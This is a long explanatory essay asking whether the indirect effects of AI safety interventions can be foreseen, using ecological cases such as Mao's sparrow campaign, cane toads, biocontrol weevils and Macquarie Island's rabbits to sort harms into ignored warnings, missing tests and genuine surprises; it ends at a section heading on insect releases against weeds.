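# Can the Indirect Effects of AI Safety Interventions Be Foreseen?

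## What is an indirect effect, and why compare AI safety with ecosystems?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The work takes several forms:

- technical research, in which scientists look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended and to understand how they arrive at their outputs;
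- testing, in which developers or outsiders probe a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour;
- regulation, through which governments set duties for the companies that build the models;
- public advocacy, in which campaigners press companies and governments to take more care or to slow down.

Each of these is an intervention, a deliberate attempt to change the course of events. Its direct effect is the change its backers hope to make in its target. An indirect effect is any other change it causes, through other people, other species, institutions or later events. Suppose a government requires companies to test their models before release. The direct effect, if the law works, is that fewer dangerous models reach the public. Indirect effects might include a company moving abroad, or a delay to a medicine that AI would have helped discover. Indirect effects aren't necessarily bad or surprising.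 Mal Graham's *Indirect effects in longtermism* (2025), the source of the medicine example, defines direct effects in almost the same way, as an act's intended consequences. Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, uses the terms "target" and "nontarget" effects.

The sign of an effect is whether it is good or bad on balance, and one can ask about the sign of a single effect or of all of them added up. An intervention backfires when it worsens the very thing it was supposed to improve. A testing law that delays a medicine has a cost; a testing law that makes dangerous models more common has backfired. (Writers on animal welfare often use the word more loosely, for any intervention whose harms outweigh its benefits.)

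Measuring any of these effects requires an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention. If a company publishes a safety technique that a rival would have found two months later, the publication's effects, good and bad, are those of having the technique two months earlier. Since nobody knows in advance which outcome will follow, people who compare interventions often use expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, suppose a testing law has a 60% chance of preventing 10 units of harm and a 40% chance of causing 12 units by driving work to a less careful developer (the figures are invented). Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12, or +1.2. If each outcome had a 50% chance, the expected value would be −1.

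People often worry that AI safety work speeds up the development of more capable AI and that it intensifies competition between developers. Critics of intervening in nature go further, arguing that ecosystems are so complex that nobody can know whether an intervention will do more good than harm. If they are right, the same might be true of AI, where companies, governments and technologies all affect one another.

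### The case against large interventions in nature

Enormous numbers of wild animals die young from hunger, disease, parasites and predators, and some philosophers argue that people ought to reduce this suffering where they can. In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves accept that the suffering gives us a reason to act. But they point out that writers who favour helping wild animals all concede that nobody should intervene without enough confidence that the intervention will not make matters worse. Delon and Purves think nobody has that confidence about large interventions, or will have it in the foreseeable future.

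They examine two proposals. The philosopher Kyle Johannsen has suggested lowering the fertility of species that produce many young and lose most of them. In one study of the common wall lizard, for example, only 48 of 194 young reached sexual maturity. Johannsen would use gene drives, a genetic technique that spreads a chosen trait through a population over generations. David Pearce and Jeff McMahan have raised the idea of altering predators so that they no longer hunt.

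Under the fertility proposal, the prey species would have fewer young and may die out under the predation it used to survive. As prey became scarce, predators would starve. Johannsen's remedy is to engineer plants that predators can eat, but the predators would also have to want to eat them and to stop hunting, and even well-fed cats hunt. The new plants might also crowd out native ones and leave the former prey with less food. Geneticists could release a second gene drive to overwrite the first, but restoring the genes would not necessarily undo the changes to the ecosystem.

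These details illustrate a general point about resilience, the amount of disturbance an ecosystem can absorb before it tips into a different regime, a new state in which it tends to stay. Where several species do the same job, one can decline without much consequence. Reducing one species' fertility or changing another's diet removes some of that spare capacity, so the ecosystem tips more easily. An ecosystem's response also depends on its history, so two similar ecosystems can react differently to the same treatment. Delon and Purves therefore argue that large interventions are not only hard to predict but also make the ecosystem itself less predictable.

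Climate change makes prediction harder still, because how much the world warms depends on what people emit, invent and vote for. Delon and Purves quote the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who holds that nobody can do a proper cost-benefit analysis of a new technology, because the costs and benefits depend on decisions people make after its release. This part of the argument concerns human decisions rather than ecology, so it applies directly to AI. The part about food webs and spare capacity does not apply unless someone can show that the AI industry has similar tipping points.

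They conclude from this that large interventions are as likely to worsen suffering as to relieve it. That goes further than their evidence, because being unable to tell which outcome is more likely does not show that the two are equally likely. Their practical conclusion also depends on the moral premise that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If that is true, an intervention that merely might do more good than harm is not good enough.

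Delon and Purves accept small interventions, such as freeing one deer from a fence, because nobody expects them to disrupt a forest. For anything larger, they ask for models that predict the effects on biodiversity, ecosystem function and animal well-being, and they leave open whether anyone can build such models. Ecologists can gain confidence in a model through robustness analysis, which checks whether models with very different assumptions produce the same result, as some predator-prey models do. But there is a trade-off between precision, generality and realism, which the biologist Richard Levins described in 1966, so a model detailed enough to trust for one lake may be useless for another. Delon and Purves therefore recommend adaptive management, in which ecologists try a small intervention, compare the outcome with the forecast, and correct the model before going further.

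The economist Tyler Cowen had already objected in 2003 that people interfere with nature all the time without knowing the results, and that an argument from uncertainty counts against every policy, including leaving nature alone. Delon and Purves partly concede this. They say their argument may well undermine other ecological projects, but that some kinds of intervention add more unpredictability than others, and that someone who values healthy ecosystems for their own sake could still have reason to remove an invasive predator.

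### Graham's reply: the birds and the glass

In November 2025 Graham, who had worked on wild animal welfare for six years, applied Cowen's objection to other good causes. She argued that people who judge actions by their consequences and think animals count should find it reasonable to work on wild animal welfare if they find it reasonable to work on global health or AI safety. Wild Animal Initiative had made an earlier version of the argument. It said that ending animal farming would change the use of 36% of the world's crops, measured in calories, with huge consequences for wild animals, yet hardly anyone treats that as a reason to keep factory farms.

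Graham is not optimistic about prediction, as her main example shows. Collisions with windows may kill more than a billion birds a year in North America. Glass with visible dots or patterns prevents many of these deaths, so a law requiring it seems like an easy way to save birds.

Deaths from hitting windows vary in how bad they are for the bird. Some birds die quickly of bleeding in the skull, while others live for hours or weeks with fractures or a ruptured crop. Nobody knows the proportions. Graham found only two studies of birds that survive the impact, one using panes set up in a wood and the other a pilot at a single building.

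The rescued birds also die later of something else, most often a predator, after an estimated one to two extra years. The net effect on a single bird is v + w − d, where v is the value of the extra years, w is the suffering of the window death it escaped, and d is the suffering of the death it met instead. If d is greater than v + w, the glass has made the bird worse off, which would be a backfire in the strict sense even without counting effects on other species.

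The effects on other species are even less certain. If food limits the number of birds, saving some from windows may only change which birds die and how. If the population does grow, the birds eat more insects and compete with other animals for food and space. In either case, scavengers lose a supply of carcasses. Graham knew of one study that looked for an effect on bird populations. It found none, but other experts dispute the result.

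### Four ways to handle indirect effects

Graham asked people in several fields how they deal with indirect effects and sorted their answers into four approaches, none of which she endorses.

Spotlighting, which she thinks is the most common, means judging an intervention only by its effects on a chosen group. An analyst of a health programme in Malawi looks at people in Malawi, and leaves out the farmers across the border and the animals Malawians eat. An analyst of an AI bill may worry that slower progress in the United States will shift development to China, but will rarely consider how the bill affects wild animals. When Graham asked why, people told her either that there was no such effect or that it was too small to matter. She finds both answers plainly wrong, since the pace of AI development affects mining, land use and resource consumption. Her main point, however, is that it is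 only fair to let animal advocates use a spotlight too. If the AI analyst may consider only humans, a campaigner for safer windows may consider only birds, and no longer has to predict most of the ecological effects. She argues that wild animal welfare looks hopeless only because critics insist that it account for millions of species.

A more principled-sounding approach is to count everyone at first, then set aside the effects we are clueless about, meaning those we have no adequate reason to call good, bad or neutral on balance. Philosophers have recently proposed a formal version called bracketing. Someone confident that patterned glass helps birds and harms insects could weigh those two effects and set aside the rest. It is an open question whether this is legitimate, but Graham sees no way it could be legitimate for AI policy and not for birds.

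Other people put a precise probability on every outcome they can think of, with an allowance for outcomes they cannot. Graham objects that the answers are unstable. When the good and bad effects are both large and uncertain, the total is near zero, and a small piece of news can reverse its sign. No movement could run a campaign that it had to endorse one month and oppose the next. *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, gives an example. A welfare reform raises the price of chicken, so some shoppers switch to fish and shrimp, which are smaller, and more animals suffer for the same amount of food. Measured against the chickens' total suffering, the reform might relieve 5% to 30%, and the switch might add 0.5% to 25%. The net effect could be anywhere from a 29.5% fall in suffering to a 20% rise. DiGiovanni regards any single pair of figures from those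 ranges as arbitrary, in which case a precise total hides how arbitrary its inputs are.

The last group accepts that it cannot foresee effects on ecosystems and looks for ecologically inert interventions, which leave wild populations unchanged. Stunning wild-caught fish before slaughter might qualify, and so might controlling island rodents with contraceptives instead of poison. AI safety work almost certainly does not qualify, because anything that changes the course of AI changes how people use land. Graham also worries that this approach would limit people to tiny improvements.

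*Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, takes a milder version of this last approach that keeps the expected-value sum. According to the summary in Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, the paper heavily discounts the benefits of any intervention that disturbs an ecosystem and gives extra weight to irreversible losses, such as extinctions. It also treats humanity's poor record in nature as weak evidence, because past interventions served economic or conservation goals and relied on less developed science. The point about the science is fair, but the point about goals is less convincing, because kind motives don't make a food web easier to predict. *Wild animal suffering*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly recommends caution, careful monitoring and only reversible actions. In AI safety,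 passing a law, which a legislature can later repeal, fits that advice better than publishing a technique, which cannot be undone.

Graham makes a parity argument about AI safety and bird-safe glass. As she acknowledges, it would hold if both were worth doing, and also if nobody had grounds for doing either.

### What her readers objected

One commenter thought Graham had addressed only half of the problem, because a cause's tractability depends on public acceptance as well as on how nature works. The commenter expected most people to object to interventions in the wild. Graham answered that 22 cities, including New York and Washington, had already passed rules on bird-safe glass, and that California had banned a class of rat poisons. Another reader suspected that those measures passed for the sake of pets, children and birds of prey. Public support doesn't settle whether a measure's effects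 can be predicted, since a popular measure can still do more harm than good.

A reader who works on AI safety defended precise probabilities and had hardly ever met colleagues who were unwilling to give them. The reader argued that the future may be very large and very good, that people today can plausibly make a catastrophic loss of it less likely, and that the arrival of powerful AI is an unusually good time to try. On this view, probabilities are betting odds that express how confident someone is, and they don't require a detailed model. Graham suspected that people in the field use precise probabilities to choose AI as their cause, then switch to spotlighting when they choose projects within it. The reader disputed the word "spotlighting", because anyone in an AI safety discussion may object that a project will help China, polarise voters or hurt animals. But the reader admitted to having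 basically never seen a cost-effectiveness estimate in AI safety that traced such effects in detail. The reader's best public example, an estimate of the value of donating to a congressional candidate, ended at "government action on AI safety" and left out the chance that a law would provoke a backlash. This is one person's impression, but that person works in the field and had reason to give a more favourable account.

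Jim Buhler, who has written on how people handle such uncertainty, objected to a different step. Many people in AI safety are longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter most. They can accept that AI policy greatly affects wild animals but still consider those effects small compared with the fate of the digital minds or altered humans they expect to exist later. They would then disagree with Graham about the size of the effects, not tractability. Buhler was describing this position more than defending it, and added that it seems to require precise probabilities about who will exist in the far future. Graham has heard such figures, such as an 80% chance that sentient machines rather than wild animals will dominate the universe, and finds them strange.

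### Three different questions about scope

Much of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Someone who asks whether a testing law will do more good than harm may have any of three scopes in mind.

The narrowest is AI risk itself, that is, whether the law will make an AI catastrophe less likely once we count the companies that move abroad, the rivals that speed up and the voters who turn against regulation. These effects work through people and institutions, and many would appear within months or years. An analyst can compare them with the effects of earlier laws.

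A wider question is whether the law improves humanity's long-run future. Answering it also requires considering the delayed medicine and the possibility that a dictatorship uses AI to entrench itself for centuries. Forecasters will get little feedback in time to correct such a forecast.

The widest question is how an intervention affects every sentient being, including wild animals and possible digital minds. Delon and Purves work at close to this scope, since they ask about the total suffering across an ecosystem. Graham's parity argument is also strongest here. Anyone who demands a full account of the effects on insects before approving a pane of glass should demand the same before approving an AI law, and nobody can supply it.

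Her argument has much less force at the narrowest scope. A person can know very little about how a testing law affects insects and still have good evidence about whether companies will evade it. That evidence does not settle whether the law is good all things considered. Using it to judge the law overall requires a reason to set the other effects aside, such as bracketing, or the belief of Buhler's longtermists that the outcome for AI outweighs everything else.

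American courts have ruled on a practical version of this problem. *NEPA, Reconsidered*, from Duquesne University School of Law, describes a federal agency's 3,600-page study of an 88-mile railway out of an oil-producing basin in Utah. The agency declined to fully examine the extra drilling and refining the railway would bring. An appeals court threw out the railway's approval because those effects were "reasonably foreseeable". In 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that the lower court should have deferred more to the agency. So the law does not always require agencies to study foreseeable effects.

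### Was the harm foreseeable?

Arguments about complexity often rely on past disasters. But a disaster alone shows only that something went wrong, which can happen in at least three ways. Perhaps someone foresaw the harm, and the people in charge went ahead anyway. Perhaps nobody foresaw it, although methods available at the time would have revealed it to anyone who looked. Or perhaps no method that existed then could have revealed it.

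A harm is evidence that a system is too complex to predict only if no existing method could have foreseen it. Some harms happen because decision-makers ignored a warning, which better science would not have fixed, and others because nobody did a study that would have helped. Wild Animal Initiative imagines a new insecticide that kills insects less painfully but leaches into the soil and poisons worms. Laboratory tests on worms could reveal the poisoning. It is much harder to predict what would then happen to the birds that eat the worms, and to everything that depends on the birds.

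The sociologist Robert Merton made a related distinction in 1936, in the article that opened the modern study of unanticipated consequences. Adriana Mica's *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (2015) reports that his reasons people fail to anticipate consequences include ignorance, error and the "imperious immediacy of interests", meaning that people want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider other effects. More knowledge would cure only ignorance, and only if that knowledge exists.

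The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) exempts a manufacturer from liability for harm caused by a defect if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Two features of this rule are also useful outside court: the standard is what science could have revealed, not what the manufacturer knew, and the burden of proof falls on the party claiming that the harm was undiscoverable.

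Sorting real cases this way takes care, because hindsight can make warnings look more prescient than they were. After a failure, someone can nearly always find a memo that predicted it, but people rarely look for the memos that predicted disasters that never happened. A warning therefore counts for more if it named the mechanism as well as the danger, and if it was based on evidence that others could have checked at the time. Whether a method was "available" is also a matter of degree. A week of laboratory work and a ten-year field trial may both be possible, but it is harder to blame someone for skipping the trial.

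## Which ecological interventions went wrong, and was the harm foreseeable?

In each of the six cases below, someone added a species to a place, or removed one, to solve a real problem. The cases can show whether anyone was in a position to foresee the harm, but not how often such interventions fail, because they are famous for having gone wrong.

### China's sparrows

In 1955 farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows were eating their grain, and Mao put sparrows on a list of four pests to eliminate nationwide, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Large-scale killing began in 1958, when millions of people smashed nests and eggs, shot at sparrows with slingshots, and banged pots to keep them flying until they dropped from exhaustion. Within two years they had killed an estimated two billion sparrows, and the species had almost vanished from China.

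Adult sparrows eat grain, especially in winter. But in spring and summer they feed their young on insects, which can make up 70% to 80% of a fledgling's diet, and they prey on the locusts and planthoppers that attack crops. Without sparrows, these pests could multiply and reduce harvests. Harvests did fall, and an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people starved between 1959 and 1961. Historians had long suspected that the loss of sparrows contributed to the famine, but so did collectivised farming, grain exports and excessive state requisitions, and it was hard to tell how much each had mattered.

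Frank, Wang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of killing the sparrows in *Campaigning for Extinction* (2025). Nobody had counted the birds in the 1950s, so they used modern sightings and environmental data to score how well each county suited sparrows, assuming that the most suitable counties lost the most birds. They followed harvests in 610 rural counties from 1954 to 1965. Before the campaign, a county's score had no relation to its harvests. Afterwards, each rise of one standard deviation in the score (a typical difference between counties) was associated with an extra fall of 5.3% in rice yields and 8.7% in wheat yields. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground where these pests do less damage, did better in the same counties.

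The government then demanded more grain from the counties where sparrows had been most common, apparently because it expected their harvests to rise. Frank and colleagues attribute to the campaign about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields and nearly two million deaths, or between 4% and 12% of the famine's total. Their evidence is weakest on the insects, because county records did not track pest outbreaks and they had to infer the infestations from the pattern of losses and from accounts written at the time. The estimates hold up after adjusting for other upheavals of those years, such as the push to make steel and the loss of livestock.

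There is much less evidence for the popular claim that China later had to import 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union. Frank and colleagues found no formal record of the purchase, only mentions in popular articles and a book by the philosopher Slavoj Žižek.

Scientists had objected before the killing began. The biologist Zhu Xi pointed out that Frederick the Great had reportedly attacked Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests, and had to bring in birds from abroad. Zhu also noted that cities in the United States and Australia had imported sparrows to control insects. He asked for more research, but Mao went ahead. In late 1959, when insects were stripping the trees in many cities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao detailed data on what sparrows eat. The following March, he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests.

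The ignored warning was a good one because it named the mechanism, and anyone could have checked its evidence by examining what sparrows ate. China's biologists had anticipated the increase in insects, although a summary on VoxDev, a development economics site, attributes the harm to a failure to anticipate second-order effects. The biologists could hardly have predicted the death toll, however, because it depended on how much grain officials would keep taking from counties whose crops were failing.

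### Cane toads in Australia

In 1935 scientists working for Queensland's sugar industry imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles whose larvae destroy the roots of sugar cane. The toads rarely met the beetles, because the larvae live underground and the adults feed high in the leaves. But the toads bred quickly and spread across northern Australia.

Cane toads are poisonous, and Australia had no native toads, so its predators had no experience of them. Many that bit one died. Rick Shine (2010) concluded in *The Ecological Impact of Invasive Cane Toads in Australia* that the toads did far more damage by poisoning predators than by eating other animals. Northern quolls (cat-sized marsupials) and large monitor lizards declined sharply as the toads arrived, with lizard numbers falling by more than 80% at some sites. Some predators recovered over the following decades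 as the survivors learned to avoid toads.

Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, had protested that the toads, with no enemies and a huge appetite, might become as great a pest as the rabbit. The federal government briefly stopped further releases, then let them resume in 1936. Froggatt was right about the danger, but his warning was weaker than Zhu's because he worried mostly about what the toads would eat, rather than the predators they would poison. Offering a few toads to captive quolls and lizards would have revealed the poisoning within days.

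### The wolfsnail on Moorea

The rosy wolfsnail, from the south-eastern United States, hunts other snails by following their slime. In 1977 officials released it on Moorea, an island in French Polynesia, to control the giant African snail, which was eating crops. The wolfsnail also ate *Partula*, a group of small tree snails that geneticists had studied there for decades because the snails differed from one valley to the next.

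Three of those geneticists, Bryan Clarke, James Murray and Michael Johnson, reported in *The extinction of endemic species by a program of biological control* (1984) that the wolfsnail was advancing by about 1.2 km a year and wiping out *Partula* as it went. They predicted that almost all of Moorea's *Partula* species would be gone from the wild within a few years. By 1987 biologists could find none there, although later searches found a few survivors. It is doubtful that the wolfsnail even reduced the number of giant snails, which often decline on their own.

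People could have foreseen this harm without a model of the island. The wolfsnail was known to eat many kinds of snail, and Hawaii, which has its own rare tree snails, had released it 22 years earlier. Testing whether it would eat *Partula* would have taken an afternoon, but the people responsible were trying to protect gardens and plantations, and the result would have mattered only to someone who also cared about the native snails.

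### The thistle weevil

A better-studied intervention had a similarly narrow purpose. Musk thistle is a European plant that invades North American pastures. From the late 1960s, agricultural agencies in Canada and the United States released *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a European weevil whose larvae eat the developing seeds inside the flower head.

In 1993 the ecologist Svata Louda and her colleagues were studying native plants on two prairie reserves in Nebraska when they found the weevil, which they had not seen there before, breeding in the Platte thistle, a harmless native. *Ecological Effects of an Insect Introduced for the Biological Control of Weeds* (Louda and colleagues, 1997) reported that infested heads of Platte thistle produced about 86% fewer viable seeds. The weevil has since turned up on at least 25 other native species, according to *Host Utilization of Field-Caged Native and Introduced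 Thistle Species by Rhinocyllus conicus* (Wiggins, Grant and colleagues, 2010). Pitcher's thistle, a rare, federally protected plant, may also be at risk. In the laboratory tests described in *Evaluation of ecological risk to populations of a threatened plant* (2005), the weevils showed no significant preference between it and the comparison thistle.

Arnett and Louda (2002) tested whether the weevil had evolved a new taste after its release, a change that would have been hard to foresee. They found that its larvae still grew faster and larger on musk thistle than on Platte thistle, and that its preferences had not changed enough to explain the harm. A weevil's ranking of plants in a laboratory is therefore not enough to predict the damage it will do, because an insect can badly damage its second choice if there are enough insects and their favourite plant is scarce or flowers at a different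 time.

The scientists who tested the weevil in the 1960s knew that it could develop on thistles of the genus *Cirsium*, which includes the Platte thistle and many other American natives. But harm to native plants was not a major part of the testing programme, and they did not follow up this warning sign, since their job was to protect crops and most people regarded thistles as weeds. So a test was missing here, although it would have taken longer than on Moorea. Laboratory work could show that the weevil was able to eat native thistles, but finding out how much harm it would do in a prairie would also have required field studies.

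Some practitioners called the *Rhinocyllus* case isolated. Louda and O'Brien (2002), in *Unexpected Ecological Effects of Distributing the Exotic Weevil, Larinus planus*, then described unexpected effects from a second European weevil, which people were still distributing to control Canada thistle. Takahashi et al. (2009) reported a third weevil, seen feeding on a native thistle in 2004. In a thesis on the first two, *Ecological Effects of the Biocontrol Insects, Larinus Planus and Rhinocyllus Conicus*, Dodge argued that nobody should be surprised, because people choose control insects that spread easily, breed fast and settle almost anywhere, and these same traits make an insect invasive. After the first case, anyone releasing another thistle weevil had been warned of the risk. *Rhinocyllus* is no longer approved in the United States, though iBiocontrol, a reference site on such insects,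 lists it as approved in Canada.

### Gall flies, mice and a virus

Two species of gall fly did what their testers expected and still caused trouble. Agencies in Canada and the United States released them in the early 1970s against spotted knapweed, another European invader. The flies lay their eggs in the flower heads, where the larvae form hard swellings called galls and reduce seed production. They attacked only knapweed and its close relatives, which is the usual safety standard for such insects.

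However, the flies did not kill enough knapweed. The plant remained abundant, so the flies became abundant too, and their larvae spent each winter in the dead flower heads, giving deer mice a large supply of food in the hungriest season. Dean Pearson and Ragan Callaway (2006), in *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations*, found that mice with antibodies to Sin Nombre virus were more than three times as abundant where the larvae were available. People can catch this virus from mice, and it is often fatal to them. The study did not count human cases, so it shows a risk to people but not whether more of them were infected.

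Of the six cases, this one comes closest to being unforeseeable. Researchers discovered Sin Nombre virus only in 1993, some twenty years after the first releases, so nobody in the early 1970s could have tested for an effect on it. Someone could have noticed that mice eat the larvae, and might have guessed that more mice would mean more disease of some kind, but they could not have warned of this virus specifically.

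### Macquarie Island: cats, rabbits and a disputed cause

Macquarie Island is a strip of grassland and rock 34 km long, about halfway between Australia and Antarctica, where petrels and other seabirds nest in burrows. Nineteenth-century sealers brought cats and rabbits, and rats and mice came ashore with them. By the 1970s cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, and rabbits were grazing the slopes bare. *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact* (Terauds, Doube and colleagues, 2014) estimates the rabbit population at about 355,000 in 1977.

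The following year Tasmania's parks service introduced myxoma virus, which is deadly to rabbits. Fleas carry the virus between rabbits, and spreading them across the island had taken ten years of releases, starting in 1968. Even then, rangers had to infect more rabbits almost every year to keep the virus spreading. Within a decade there were fewer than 30,000 rabbits, and the plants were growing back.

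This first success in controlling rabbits had side effects, some of them welcome. With fewer rabbits to eat, cats turned to wekas, flightless birds from New Zealand that sealers had also introduced and that preyed on petrels. Weka numbers collapsed. Brothers and Copson (1988), in *Macquarie Island flora and fauna management*, reported that rabbit control had affected the other introduced animals far more than expected. They wanted to eradicate both wekas and cats before the petrels returned and gave these predators more to eat. They also thought managers would have to control rabbits indefinitely, and feared that a half-finished programme might leave worse problems than it solved.

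The last cat died in 2000. By then rabbits were already increasing, and in 2005 they reached about 222,000. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) argued in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* that cats had been holding the rabbits down, and that killing the cats set off a trophic cascade, a change that passes down a food chain from predators to plants. According to a summary from the University of Waikato, rabbits had altered the vegetation on 36% of the island by 2007, moderately or severely on 17.5%. Bergstrom's team estimated the cost of further conservation work at more than 24 million Australian dollars.

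Later in 2009, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues objected in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that the supply of the virus had been running out at the same time. The laboratory that made it had no new stock from early 1999 to late 2000, produced one last batch, and then stopped. Rangers used that batch on smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006, four years after its expiry date. In 2004 many living rabbits carried antibodies, showing that they had been exposed to the virus and had not yet died of it. Twenty years of regrowth had also given the rabbits plenty to eat, and several warm autumns may have helped their young survive.

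Dowding and colleagues doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Cats had already lived on the island for about sixty years when rabbits established themselves there, and rabbits reached enormous numbers in the 1970s despite the cats. Rabbits also breed so fast that finding them in the cats' diet doesn't prove much about control. At 19.3 young per breeding female, 2,000 females would produce almost 40,000 young in a year, while the cats could eat perhaps 4,000 to 13,700 rabbits. In the original statistical analysis, once the years before the virus were included, the virus and rainfall predicted rabbit numbers best, and cats became a significant predictor only when the virus was left out.

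In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, the original team replied that cats had not needed rabbits in the nineteenth century because the island was full of seabirds. By 1997, most of the seabirds were gone and rabbits were the cats' main food. The team also re-ran its analysis for 1991 to 2006, using records obtained from the parks service of how many rabbits rangers had shot each year with virus-soaked pellets. To allow for the expired stock, the team treated the virus as almost absent from 2003 onward. Removing the cats still accounted for about 20,000 extra rabbits on one set of counts and 40,000 on the other. The virus had a small effect on the first set and no significant effect on the second.

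That strengthens the case that removing the cats was to blame, but sixteen years of data from one island are weak evidence, especially since the strength of the virus in the last four years is assumed. The two explanations may also be linked. Sick, half-blind rabbits are easy prey, and the virus may have reduced the population to a level that cats could maintain. If so, the rabbits stayed scarce only while both cats and virus were present. Bergstrom and colleagues could not test this because their original data contained no period when both were absent. Both were absent after 2006, but those years don't resolve the question because the rabbits had probably begun to run out of food.

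Springer (2016), in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, accused Bergstrom's team of ignoring earlier rabbit booms and never explaining how rabbits had established themselves alongside cats. Yet the 2009 reply had dealt with both points. Springer also cited the 2014 rabbit counts as evidence for the virus explanation, although Terauds and colleagues, of whom Springer was one, had reached no conclusion about the cause. Springer was not a neutral judge, because he worked for the parks service, which had removed the cats. The NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub (2017), an Australian research programme, thought the most likely explanation was a combination of the cats' removal, a less effective virus and the regrown vegetation. That seems the safest reading, since even Dowding's team included the loss of the cats among four possible causes.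 How much each one contributed is still disputed.

### Did Macquarie's managers see it coming?

The planners foresaw that rabbits might increase once the cats were removed. Their 1996 plan mentioned this, set aside money for the virus used to control rabbits, and made rabbit control part of the operation. Bergstrom and colleagues reply that the plan gave the possibility only one sentence. The planners mainly worried that cats deprived of rabbits would eat the remaining seabirds. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that if managers had expected such a large increase, they would have looked for other ways to control rabbits as soon as they knew the virus was running out.

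They did not foresee how large the effect would be, and the reason depends on which cause mattered most. If it was the virus, they failed to check whether its only supplier would keep making it, which required no knowledge of ecology. If it was the cats, they failed to estimate how many more rabbits would survive without them. That estimate would have been difficult, since ecologists with all the later data still disagree about the answer.

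Removing the cats achieved its purpose, which was to save seabirds, so it wasn't a backfire in the strict sense either. Grey petrels bred on the island again in 2000 after an absence of more than 80 years. The Conversation's *Ridding Macquarie Island of pests pays off as seabirds come back*, by researchers who surveyed the island's petrels, reports that in the 1970s cats ate about 11,000 white-headed petrels a year and only 15% of nests produced a fledgling. About 80% now do, though the later removal of rats will have helped. Some of this gain came with harm to the vegetation, at least for a time.

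Bergstrom's team thought that one larger programme against all the invasive species might have worked better and cost less than removing them one at a time. Dowding and colleagues replied that nobody then knew how to clear rabbits and rodents from so large an island. They also denied that removing the cats had caused the 24 million dollar expense. They argued that managers had planned since 1991 to deal with the other pests when they could, and that most of the money would go on bait and helicopters however many rabbits there were.

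The parks service eventually removed the rest together. It first tried dropping poisoned bait in 2010, but bad weather stopped the work after only about 8% of the island had been covered. Searchers found 960 dead animals in the baited area, including seabirds that had scavenged poisoned carcasses. Before trying again, the team released a different rabbit virus, which killed an estimated 80% to 90% of the rabbits and left far fewer poisoned bodies for birds to eat. In 2011 helicopters baited the whole island twice, and searchers found 0.11 carcasses per hectare, compared with 0.93 in the area baited the year before. Hunters then killed the last 13 rabbits, and handlers with dogs searched for nearly three years before the service declared success in 2014. According to Springer, the project cost about 20 million dollars, less than its budget.

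The bird deaths were an indirect effect that the environmental impact statement had predicted. Kris Carlyon, a Tasmanian government biologist, calls them "a price we were prepared to pay" in the Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island's astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits*. Most of the affected species have been recovering. Skuas, large predatory seabirds that had come to depend on rabbits, will probably settle at a lower number. Brothers and Copson had already described in 1988 how skuas changed their nesting places when rabbits became scarce.

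### Sorting the cases

In two of the six cases, the people in charge overrode warnings. Zhu had warned about the sparrows and Froggatt, less precisely, about the toads. In two others, the wolfsnail and the thistle weevil, foreseeing the harm required a test that nobody ran, though existing evidence suggested running it. The gall flies' effect on hantavirus was a surprise, or nearly so. The harm on Macquarie was partly foreseen, because managers expected rabbits to increase but not by how much, and they relied on a safeguard that failed.

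This count probably makes nature look more predictable than it is. People have little reason to look for harms they had no reason to expect, so those harms are the most likely to be missing from the record. Ecologists know about the harms counted here because someone happened to be watching the right species. Louda's team found the weevil by accident, more than twenty years after its release, and researchers found the link between flies, mice and the virus only because they tested the mice.

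## How often do ecological interventions backfire, and how well can ecologists predict it?

To find out how often interventions like these go wrong, ecologists have to count whole classes of them, including successes and forgotten cases. They have done this for removing invasive animals from islands and for releasing insects to control weeds. On islands, researchers record whether the target animal disappeared. For weeds, they record whether the released insect also attacked other plants, so neither count measures backfires in the strict sense.

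### Removing animals from islands

In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (2022), Spatz, Holmes and colleagues compiled records of 1,550 attempts to remove invasive animals from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. More than half targeted rats. Of the 1,227 attempts they classed as successes or failures, 1,081 (88%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 73% for mice to 96% for stoats, weasels and their relatives.

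The calculation leaves out 167 attempts in which the animals disappeared but later came back. Most of these animals were rats, which are good at stowing away on boats. Counting these attempts as failures lowers the success rate to 78%. Spatz and colleagues say conservationists tend not to report failures, so the true rate is probably even lower.

Success here means only that the target species is gone. By that definition, the removal of Macquarie's cats was a success regardless of its effect on the vegetation. A failed attempt didn't necessarily backfire, since it may have left the island as it was. *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* cites clear evidence that native species recover after eradications. But according to *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories*, people rarely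 monitor an island beyond confirming that the invader has gone, and when they do, they usually follow only a few species. So the 88% is good evidence that managers can remove the animals they target, but not of how often the rest of the island ends up worse off.

### Releasing insects against weeds

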